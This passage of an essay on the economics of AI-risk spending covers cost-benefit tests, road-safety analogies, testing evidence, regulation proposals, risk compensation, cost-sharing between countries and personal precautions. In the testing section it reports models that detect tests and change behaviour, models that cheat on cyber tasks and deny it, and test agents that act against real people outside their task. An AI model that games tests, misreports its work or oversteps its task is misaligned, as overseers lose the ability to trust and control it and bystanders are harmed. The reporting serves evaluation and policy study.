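- Averting both gives (−1 − 1) ÷ (1 − *w*). This equals −5 when *w* is 60%, so they would pay up to 60% for both, rather than 80%.

Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes an ordinary test, since 35% is less than 40%. But paying for both leaves people with only 42% of their consumption (0.65 × 0.65).

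| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to avert exactly one, because paying for it leaves people poorer and they would feel a second sacrifice more. Martin and Pindyck also give a case with three catastrophes in which it is best to avert the second and third and accept the first, even though the first is the best one to avert alone. A government that began with its most serious danger and worked down the list would therefore make the wrong choice.

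Small projects can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose people would pay 2% of consumption to avert each of many identical catastrophes, and averting each one costs 1.5%. Martin and Pindyck find that society should avert only 17, 9 or 6 of them, depending on how strongly people dislike being poorer.

At realistic levels of AI spending, the effect is slight. A budget of $10 billion over ten years is about 0.003% of US output, and Shulman and Thornley's entire program is about 0.13%. The effect grows with larger sums. Martin and Pindyck (2020) estimate that people would permanently give up more than 10% of consumption to avert major pandemics. If people would give up 10% for pandemics and 5% for AI, the formula from the earlier paper, with the same measure of satisfaction, gives about 14% for both together. For five dangers worth 10% each, it gives 36% instead of 50%.

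These results assume that people survive each catastrophe but have less afterward, though the 2020 paper also includes disasters that kill part of the population. Extinction is different because preventing one cause is worth less if another is likely to kill everyone anyway. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of causing extinction, so humanity has a 25% chance of survival. Removing either danger raises that chance to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Removing both raises it to 100%, a gain of 75 points, which is more than the sum of the two separate gains. If each danger has only a 1% chance of causing extinction, the difference almost vanishes, and a government can assess its AI and pandemic programs separately with little error.

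## What more spending or regulation could achieve

A cost-benefit case for AI safety needs an estimate of how much a program would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley assumed theirs, and Jones used guesses that cover nearly every possible value. An analyst could improve on these estimates by splitting a program's effect into steps and looking for evidence on each.

Suppose half of AI risk comes from misuse, and better safeguards would stop one in ten of the people who would otherwise succeed. Suppose also that a $10 billion program raises the chance that companies adopt those safeguards by ten percentage points. The program then removes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of the risk. If the risk is 0.4% per decade, as the AI experts in the forecasting tournament thought, the program lowers it by 0.002 percentage points, which is more than the 0.0015 needed to break even. If the risk is 0.05%, as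 the superforecasters thought, the reduction is a sixth of what is needed.

These numbers are invented, but some could be estimated from evidence. Testers can measure how much harder safeguards make an attack, and the history of other industries gives some idea of how readily companies adopt safety measures. Nobody can measure what share of the risk comes from misuse, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

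### The record of road safety

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars, and the first standards applied to 1968 models. The death rate on American roads has fallen a great deal since then.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1921 | 24.1 |
| 1946 | 9.4 |
| 1966 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 1.5 |
| 2014 | 1.1 |

At the 1966 death rate per mile, the driving Americans did in 2014 would have killed about 167,000 people instead of 33,000. Federal safety standards don't explain the whole difference. The rate fell by about 3.3% a year between 1921 and 1966, before there were federal standards, and by about 3.4% a year between 1966 and 2014. Better roads, faster ambulances and more experienced drivers would probably have kept it falling without the standards. But the rate had risen slightly in the early 1960s, so the earlier improvements may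 have been running out.

Kahane, who estimated that many technologies together saved 613,000 lives, got around this problem by studying them one at a time, since researchers can compare deaths in similar cars with and without a particular device. Seat belts account for slightly more than half of his total. A belt cuts a front-seat passenger's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%. New cars had had belts since 1968, but in the early 1980s only about 14% of Americans wore them. If belt wearers crashed as often as everyone else, belts were preventing only about 6% of front-seat deaths. States then began to require people to wear them, and about 91% now do, which raises the figure to 41%.

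The same could happen with AI safety research. A method that works in the laboratory doesn't help if companies don't use it, like a seat belt nobody wears. A grant program may therefore achieve little until rules or customers require companies to use the methods it funds. Researchers can also tell whether a new road safety device works because enough people die on the roads every week. For AI catastrophes, they have only something like the crash test, in which they attack or provoke a system and see what it does.

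### What tests of AI systems have found

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute have measured progress against misuse by trying to get around models' safety rules. The time they needed to find a general way around the rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But every system they tested still had weaknesses, and protection varied between companies.

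This is real progress, measured by people outside the companies, but it doesn't mean that the risk fell 40-fold. Several hours of work might discourage an amateur but would hardly delay a group that had spent a year planning an attack. To estimate how many lives this saved, an analyst would need to know how many attackers have the skill and patience to get past a model's rules, and how much the model would then help them.

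Independent reviews of the whole field have reached cautious conclusions. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described better ways to train safer models and monitor their outputs, but said it was "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behavior accordingly. Regulators faced this problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because the company had programmed them to recognize the tests and pollute less during them.

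*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five leading models the Institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The result supports outside testing, since testers can't report a fault they haven't looked for. It also suggests that developers have not yet learned to train this behavior away. However, a test lowers the risk only if the developer then fixes the fault or holds the model back.

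Testing can cause harm too. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents it had given internet access for a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October. Any estimate of what testing achieves per dollar should include the cost of this extra security.

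Later that month, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that recent progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. So there is moderately good evidence that current methods work against misuse by people with little skill. There is much weaker evidence that they would work against loss of control over systems more capable than today's, the risk the Institute's directors warned the prime minister about.

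### How much money the field could use

Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 2025 group did technical research. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, which is a guess, $1 billion a year would pay for 2,000 people, and the $100 billion a year that Jones has suggested would pay for 200,000. At its recent growth rate of about 40% a year, the field would reach 2,000 people in 2027 and 200,000 in about 2040.

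The field has a greater shortage of experienced supervisors and grant evaluators than of applicants. Training programs expected to produce at least 2,000 new researchers in 2026, but organizations don't have enough experienced people to supervise them. Only a few dozen people worldwide evaluate grants in the field full-time or nearly so, and if their budgets grew tenfold in a year, they would have to judge proposals much less carefully.

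The Alignment Project, a grant program led by Britain's AI Security Institute, shows how much more good research extra money might fund right away. It received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If its full £27 million went to those 60 projects, they received £450,000 each on average. At that average, the other 41 on the shortlist would have cost about £18 million more. Even funding all 800 applications would have cost only about £360 million ($480 million), and many were presumably not worth funding.

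A government could multiply its spending on AI safety research several times without obvious waste, but probably not a thousand times. Larger sums would have to go to things that need few researchers in the field, such as computing power, protection against the theft of models, or vaccines.

### Who pays, and for what

Research is only one way to lower the risk, and some of the others cost taxpayers very little.

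| Measure | Who pays | Which risks it can lower | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Taxpayers, donors and AI companies | Loss of control, and misuse that better safeguards would stop | Companies may not use the results |
| Public testing bodies | Mostly taxpayers | Faults that testers can find before they do damage | Testers may have no power to see or stop a model |
| Mandatory rules | AI companies and their customers | Careless development and release | Rules reach only companies within a country's jurisdiction |
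| Liability | Companies at fault and their insurers | Accidents and misuse small enough to compensate | A company can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Slowing development | Investors, and people who would have benefited sooner | Mainly loss of control, if researchers use the time well | Competitors may not slow down |

The British Institute relies on companies' cooperation. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let it test their new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. A legal right of access might solve this problem at little cost to the government, whereas more money would not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended creating such a right, along with a power to halt dangerous deployments. It also pointed out that companies in the United States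 and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like Anthropic, whose yearly expenses exceed $12 billion. The law's effect will also depend heavily on how officials check what companies report. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the way California carries out the law to affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

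### Amodei's proposals and the six-week delay

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader set of rules on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and how governments oversee them, and that the right choices could make it "very small". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he wants from legislation:

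- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model (one of the most capable) or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test these models for dangers including biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its training or its internal use.
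- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. One way to do this is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones, initially 60 to 90 days.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

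Amodei wants these rules to bind everyone because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. An example with invented numbers supports his view. If five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%. Making one company perfectly safe would lower that only to 3.9%, while a rule that halved the risk at all five would lower it to 2.5%.

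Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He would also keep existing liability law, so that a company couldn't escape a lawsuit just by showing that it had followed the rules. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with both points, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risk acceptable. That criticism is fair, because Amodei gives reasons to think that care matters but no evidence for how low it could bring the risk.

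Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

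The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, largely because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. In the same model, if companies observed the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

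Two or three days is a short delay if the aim is to postpone danger, but Amodei's stated aim was to improve security and alignment. The delay would be worthwhile if those six weeks stopped a thief from copying the model. Lifland's estimate doesn't measure that benefit, and Amodei hasn't published a measure of it either. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, and the delay held back those benefits by three days, about 51,000 more people would die. Lowering the chance of extinction by only 1 in 160,000 would prevent as many deaths on average.

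Lifland supports the proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators but thinks the plan as a whole would not slow AI development nearly enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, not a year or two. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI, which current test results cannot settle.

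### Safer systems and greater risks

Spending on safety can also achieve less than expected because people take more risks when they feel safer, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect or none. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws reduced deaths among people in cars without increasing deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which would have risen if people had driven more recklessly. The evidence for risk compensation is stronger in NASCAR racing, where drivers have much more to gain from going slightly faster.

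The economist Philip Trammell has analyzed how this could work in AI. In his model, a company chooses how capable a system to release, *C*, after others have done an amount *S* of safety work. The chance that the system causes no catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), so more safety work makes any given level of capability less dangerous. If there is no catastrophe, the company gets a benefit of *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The company maximizes e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*) by setting *C* to *S* − *k*, or to zero if *S* is smaller than *k*.

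The table shows what happens when *k* is 1.

| Safety work *S* | Capability the company chooses | Chance of no catastrophe | Chance if capability stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

Safety work backfires here. When *S* is 1, AI is so dangerous that the company doesn't release it. More safety work makes a release worthwhile, and the company then adds so much capability that the total danger grows. Similarly, hardly anyone would have died in plane crashes if airplanes had stayed too dangerous for passengers, as the first ones were.

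The result depends on the company having much more to gain from extra capability. If a law or the limits of the technology held *C* at 3, raising *S* from 4 to 8 would increase the chance of no catastrophe from 47% to 69%. Safety work is also fully effective if companies are already building the most capable systems they can, because they can't respond to lower risk by speeding up. Trammell thought this was roughly the situation in AI when he wrote, but that it could change, and he didn't claim to know how large the effect would be.

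According to Lotz, Anthropic has paused some model launches for safety reasons. A company that holds back a model until its safeguards improve will release it when they do, so the public gets the benefits of the model, but the risk falls by less than the improvement in safeguards would suggest. If the release offset half the effect of a safety research program, the program would have to be twice as effective to pass the same cost-benefit test. Trammell notes that this offsetting is less of a problem for a cap on capabilities, or for tests that show a company its system is more dangerous than it thought. Governments could therefore get more from safety research by combining it with rules.

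### Costs and restraint across borders

Other countries can also offset a slowdown. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If American companies stopped for longer than the gap, Chinese companies could take the lead, and any reduction in risk would depend on how careful the Chinese companies were. Amodei proposes combining American rules with controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on China's use of foreign data centers, and better protection against the theft of models. These measures might lengthen the American lead, but probably not by the many years Lifland thinks are needed.

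Published safety research can make foreign AI systems safer at no extra cost, which is one reason each country spends too little on it. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 saves about 70,000 lives worldwide in expectation, of which about 2,800 are American. An American agency that counts only American lives therefore ignores 96% of the benefit.

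Suppose a project costs $1 billion and would save 50 American lives and 1,200 others. At $14.2 million each, the American lives are worth $710 million, so the United States would reject the project if it had to pay the whole cost. If other countries paid $300 million, the American share would fall to $700 million, slightly less than the value of the American lives saved, and the United States would accept the project. Cost-sharing lets governments fund work that is worth its full cost to them as a group but not to any single country, although it doesn't make the work more effective.

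Smaller countries need partners even more. For a country of 10 million people, about the size of Sweden, the same 1-in-65,000 reduction saves about 85 lives, worth $1.2 billion. No such country would pay $10 billion for it alone, but ten of them could pay $1 billion each and all benefit. Each would benefit more if the other nine paid the full amount. With nine contributors, each country's share rises to $1.1 billion, which is still worthwhile, but with eight it rises to $1.25 billion, which is more than the benefit to each country, and the agreement fails.

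Countries already share some of the work. The Alignment Project combines money from the British, Canadian and Australian governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union that completed its first joint guidance on testing in July. China isn't a member, but according to Amodei's essay, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

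Countries can share costs more easily than they can agree to slow AI development, because a country that breaks a promise to slow down may gain an advantage over those that keep it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with a similar temptation. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1991 richer members paid much of the cost of poorer members' switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. An AI agreement could reward countries for joining by giving them access to advanced chips, since few companies can make them. But a secret training run would be harder for inspectors to detect than a refrigerant factory, and no country had to give up a possible military advantage to protect the ozone layer.

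## How much care an individual should give AI risk compared with personal safety

A government that pays for AI safety protects millions of its own citizens. An individual who pays for it also protects those people, but each by only a minute amount, and the individual's own share of the benefit is worth far less than a cent. By contrast, people who take precautions for their own safety usually get most of the protection themselves.

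### What people spend on their own safety

The main drawback of seat belts is the time they take to fasten. Someone who makes four trips a day and takes five seconds to buckle up each time spends about two hours a year on it. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) estimates that belts saved 14,955 lives in 2017. Spread over about 325 million Americans, that is 46 micromorts avoided per person, worth $460 at a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Buckling up is therefore worth about $230 per hour spent.

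The estimate relies on the finding that seat belts cut the risk of death by 45% in the front seat of a car. The National Safety Council gives 60% for light trucks. A simple count of deaths would suggest an even larger effect. In 2024, 8.8% of adults in front seats were unbelted, but they made up 39.7% of the daytime deaths. If both groups had crashed equally often and equally hard, a 45% reduction would make the unbelted share about 15%. People who don't wear seat belts probably also drive more dangerously, which would help explain the difference.

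Smoke alarms are also worth much more than they cost. Working alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, according to Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024). Home fires kill roughly 2,900 Americans a year, or 9 micromorts per person. Suppose two people without an alarm each face 10 micromorts a year. Alarms would reduce their combined risk by 12 micromorts a year, which is worth $120. Three $20 alarms that last ten years cost $6 a year.

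The 60% is less certain than the figure for belts. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, an older NFPA report, compared reported fires in homes with and without alarms. The death rate was 63% lower with hardwired alarms but only 23% lower with battery-powered ones. Hardwired alarms are more common in newer houses, which may be safer anyway. But people who hear an alarm and put out a small fire themselves may never report it, so the comparison misses some successes. Even with a 23% reduction, the alarms in the example would be worth $46 a year. Yet 61% of American households test their alarms less often than they should.

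The review *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* includes an analysis of 16 studies in which helmet wearers had 60% lower odds of a head injury. Their odds of a fatal injury were 73% lower, with a plausible range of 29% to 90%. Deaths are rare enough that a single study often can't show whether helmets prevent them. *Bicycle helmets are associated with fewer and less severe head injuries* found that wearers needed less brain surgery, but no significant difference in deaths within 30 days.

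Home security is the most expensive of these precautions. About 19% of American households with internet access pay for professional monitoring, and the average home security service costs $54 a month, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Parks Associates Finds US Residential Security Market Growing and Evolving* (2025). To be worth $648 a year as protection against death alone, the service would have to remove 65 micromorts a year from the household, about half of one person's road risk. Burglars kill few people, so most customers must be paying to protect property and to feel safer.

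Many studies have estimated the value of a statistical life (VSL) from people's choices about their own safety, counting time and discomfort as well as money. Blomquist (2003) reviewed these studies in *Self Protection and Averting Behavior, Values of Statistical Lives* and settled on a VSL of about $4 million in 2000 dollars, or roughly $7.5 million today. One study examined American states that raised speed limits on rural highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour. Drivers went about 2 miles an hour faster, deaths rose by about 35%, and drivers saved 125,000 hours, or 14 years, for each life lost.

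People are not very consistent, however, in how much they value safety. Viscusi and Hakes (2007), in *Automobile Seatbelt Usage and the Value of Statistical Life*, found that Americans' seatbelt use implied values of a statistical life from $1.9 million to $8.4 million. Andersson (2012), in *Consistency in preferences for road safety*, found that the value implied by helmet use in Sweden was seven times the value implied by seatbelt use. Being as careful about AI as people are about other dangers is therefore a vague standard, even before we consider who benefits.

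### What $1,000 buys

Lower AI risk is a public good, unlike the protection a seat belt gives its wearer. Shulman and Thornley propose a $400 billion program to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and we can use those figures to work out what one contribution would do. Suppose an American adds $1,000, nobody else changes what they pay, the value of a statistical life is $10 million, and there is no discounting.

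- The $1,000 is 1/400,000,000 of the budget, so it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 400 billion.
- The catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the giver's own risk of death falls by 1 in 720 billion. At $10 million per life, this is worth $0.000014, or about a thousandth of a cent.
- All 330 million Americans get the same reduction, which together is worth about $4,600.

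This assumes that every dollar achieves as much as the program's average dollar. In practice, the first few billion might pay for the best measures, and a donation on top of a full budget might do very little. But the assumption hardly affects the conclusion about self-interest. Even if the $1,000 were a thousand times as effective as the average, the giver would get back 1.4 cents. It would have to be 72 million times as effective to repay them in full.

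The result changes completely when other people pay too.

| Who pays $1,000 | Cost to one person | Benefit to that person |
|---|---|---|
| That person alone | $1,000 | A thousandth of a cent |
| Every American | $1,000 | About $4,600 |
| Every American except that person | Nothing | About $4,600 |

A selfish American should therefore welcome a $1,000 tax on everybody for this purpose but never donate $1,000 voluntarily. Shulman and Thornley make the point about the tax when they write that even entirely self-interested Americans have reason to hope their government does more. Voluntary funding falls short because each person does best if everyone else pays, as the last row shows.

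Concern for one's family doesn't justify the donation either. Parents often spend more on their children's safety than on their own, and Blomquist suspected that they value a child's life at least a third more than an adult's. But someone who valued the lives of a spouse and two children at twice their own would still count a benefit of only a hundredth of a cent.

Concern for strangers can change the decision because there are so many of them. If the giver values a dollar of benefit to another American at least 22% as much as a dollar of their own, the $4,600 outweighs the $1,000. Most people's giving suggests they care much less than that about strangers, but some do care that much.

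Those donors could save more lives by giving to global health, however. The best charities in that field, such as those that distribute malaria nets, save a life for about $5,000, so the $1,000 would save about 0.2 lives. Shulman and Thornley's program would save about 0.0125 lives worldwide with the same money, one-sixteenth as many. A donor could still prefer AI safety if they found a project far more effective than the program's average, or gave a lot of weight to future generations.

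### Voting for shared action

Voting presents a similar puzzle, since a selfish person has no reason to spend an hour on a vote that will almost certainly not decide the election. The economist Aaron Edlin and the political scientists Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that voting can still be rational for people who care about others. They valued a vote at roughly

*p* × (*B* + *a* × *N* × *b*)

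Here *p* is the chance that the vote decides the election, *B* is the voter's own gain if the better candidate wins, *N* is the number of other citizens, *b* is their average gain, and *a* is how much the voter cares about another person's gain compared with their own. In a larger country *p* is smaller, but *N* is larger. Science News' *Counting how votes count* explains that the argument depends on the benefit growing at least as fast as the chance of deciding the election shrinks.

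Gelman, Edlin and the forecaster Nate Silver later estimated that an American voter had on average a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose electing the better candidate would give each of 330 million people $100 worth of benefit. The expected benefit of one vote is then $550 for the country as a whole, though far less than a cent for the voter. Someone who cares a tenth as much about strangers as about themselves would value the vote at $55, which is enough to justify an hour in a queue.

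The catastrophe program would cost $400 billion and bring Americans $1.83 trillion in benefits, a net gain of $1.43 trillion. By the same formula, if an election decided whether the government adopted the program, one vote would be worth about $24,000 to the country. No real election would settle the question outright. If one candidate's victory raised the chance of adoption by only one percentage point, the vote would be worth $240, or $24 to voters who care a tenth as much about strangers as about themselves.

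The philosopher Jason Brennan objects that the chance of casting the deciding vote can be far smaller than such estimates suggest. If each of 100 million voters independently has a 50.5% chance of choosing one candidate, the probability of a tie has more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. Gelman and his colleagues avoid this result by treating the voters' leanings as uncertain, since nobody knows them that exactly. If the candidate's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10 million. Brennan's objection is still a good one in places where the result is hardly in doubt.

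Voters also can't easily tell which candidate is better. If a voter picks the better one 60% of the time, the other 40% of their votes do harm, so the $240 falls to $48. On AI, the voter may do no better than chance, because candidates say little about it and experts disagree about which rules would help. An election also decides taxes, health care and foreign policy, and it would be odd to ignore those for a one-point change in the chance of an AI program.

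Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan's argument is a reasonably sound justification for voting, though it may not describe why people vote, since many do so from habit or a sense of duty. It also applies to other ways of influencing a shared decision that take an hour or less, such as writing to a legislator or answering a public consultation. Few people do these things, so each letter or response may have more influence than a vote.

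### How worried people are

Many people are already uneasy about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults on AI's growing use in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Those who saw high risks for society most often mentioned the loss of human skills and relationships, rather than mass death. In a mid-2025 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race.

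These figures fall sharply when people weigh AI against other problems. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and in 2025 about 1% or fewer named advancing technology. Extinction also ranked low in the survey by Coleman and colleagues. So a large share of the public say the danger concerns them when a pollster brings it up, but very few think of it first.

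Stress about AI seems to be rising. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 *Stress in America* survey, 57% of adults called the rise of AI a significant source of stress, up from 49% the year before. More adults, 76%, said the same of the future of the nation. We can't tell from the survey how many people suffer seriously from fear of an AI catastrophe, because the question didn't separate that fear from fear of losing a job or being fooled by a fake video, and people can find something stressful without having an anxiety disorder.

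Psychologists once proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Darrick Evensen and colleagues tested this by questioning the same British residents in 2019 and 2020, and found little sign that the COVID-19 pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about the climate, although public attention to the climate fell. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found a similar pattern for AI.

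Someone can worry about several things at once but can read about only one at a time. Reading news about AI for an hour a week takes 52 hours a year, about 26 times as long as a year of fastening a seat belt. People who find the subject interesting lose nothing by spending that time, but it is a poor use of time for anyone reading to feel safer, because reading doesn't lower the risk.

### When worry helps

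Worry is useful when it leads people to do something that works. In a 2017 review, the psychologists Kate Sweeny and Michael Dooley noted that women who worried moderately about cancer were more likely to get screened than those who worried very little or a great deal. Screening was an effective step they could take, and afterwards they could stop thinking about cancer for a year or two.

Frightening people without giving them a step they can take tends to backfire. In 2000 Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined many experiments on frightening health messages and found that strong fear changed behavior most when the message also convinced people they could protect themselves. When it didn't, people were more likely to deny the danger or avoid thinking about it. A warning that AI may kill everyone, with no suggestion of what the reader could do, is close to the second kind.

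AI risk is more like climate change than cancer in that one person's efforts hardly affect their own safety. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed people in 32 countries and found that those with more climate anxiety reported more environmentally friendly behavior in 24 of the countries, more activism in only 12, and lower well-being in 31. These are correlations, and unhappy people may be more anxious about everything. Still, the pattern suggests that climate anxiety harms the individual more consistently than it benefits the public.

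Heavy news consumption can itself be harmful. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Alison Holman and colleagues found that people who followed the coverage for six or more hours a day reported more acute stress than people who were at or near the bombing. People who were already distressed may have watched more, but watching did not make anyone safer.

A person who thinks AI risk is eight times the road risk doesn't need to feel eight times as anxious about it. Most drivers feel no anxiety when they buckle up, because they have already decided to do it. Someone could treat AI similarly by deciding once how they will vote, whether they will give money and whether their work could help, then reconsidering when there is important news. Anxiety that continues after those decisions harms the person without making anyone safer.

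### Citizens, officials and developers

How much care someone owes to a danger depends on how much they can affect it and whether they are creating it. An ordinary citizen can do little about AI risk and bears little responsibility for it. It seems reasonable to expect them to learn enough to vote sensibly and not to dismiss the subject without looking at it. It would be hard to defend asking them to give it more thought than their own driving, since a careless driver can kill someone on any trip.

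Some citizens can do much more about AI risk than others. AI safety is short of experienced supervisors and grant evaluators, so someone with those skills might contribute far more by changing jobs than by donating. They have a reason to consider the work, much as a doctor might consider working where doctors are scarce, though few people would call it a duty.

Officials have a stronger obligation because they decide how to spend other people's money on other people's safety. The free-rider problem that excuses a private person doesn't excuse a finance minister, who can make everyone pay. An official who raised the chance of the $400 billion program being adopted by 1 in 10,000 would bring Americans an expected net gain of $143 million. However much or little ministers personally worry about AI, they have to ask for an estimate of the danger and of what could reduce it, and they shouldn't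 spend more than the evidence supports.

Developers have the heaviest duty, since they impose the risk on others and profit from doing so. A seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, while good brakes and sobriety also protect everybody else, and people judge a drunk driver much more harshly than an unbelted one. An AI company that releases a dangerous system resembles the drunk driver because it endangers others, and it can't defend itself by saying that its own share of the loss would be small.

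Individual employees can matter too. If an engineer's extra week of checks lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in a billion, it would save at least five lives on average, 400 times the effect of the citizen's $1,000. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and most checks will make no difference at all. But someone who works directly on a dangerous system can't assume, as a member of the public can, that their carelessness is too small to matter.

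### Private preparation

Some preparation for AI-related disruption protects the person who pays for it. A cyberattack, like a storm, might shut off electricity, water or card payments for several days. In March 2025 the European Commission urged households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours. A family can set aside water, tinned food, a flashlight, a battery radio and some cash for perhaps $100, and these are useful whatever caused the outage. A box of good masks is similarly cheap and would help in any pandemic, natural or engineered.

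Precautions against AI-assisted fraud are worthwhile too. Criminals can now imitate a relative's voice, so a family might agree on a password for urgent requests for money. Savings that cover a few months' expenses would help someone who lost a job to AI or fell ill.

Expensive shelters are much harder to justify. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $100,000 shelter for a family of four is worth buying only if it cuts each person's risk of death by at least 0.25 percentage points. If there were a 0.5% chance of a disaster that made it necessary, the shelter would have to save the whole family half the time. The family would need to be at home, get enough warning, and have enough food to last until the danger passed. The shelter would also be useless against an AI system that was able and determined to kill everyone.

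People who expect a catastrophe may also be tempted to stop preparing for an ordinary future. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis, finds that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less sure that anyone will be alive to benefit from long-term investments. Leaving money to their children doesn't solve this problem for parents, since extinction would kill the children as well. A greater danger therefore weakens the incentive to prevent it. As a remedy, the paper proposes binding international agreements that make societies more farsighted.

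Extinction risk may reduce the value of one person's savings less than they expect. Suppose $1,000 in a pension earns 4% a year above inflation and grows to about $3,240 in 30 years. If the risk of extinction is 1% every year, the chance of surviving those 30 years is 74%, and the expected sum is still about $2,400. The risk would have to be nearly 4% a year, or about a third per decade, to reduce the expected sum to the original $1,000. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% over the next decade therefore still has good reason to pay into a pension, see a dentist and fasten their seat belt.
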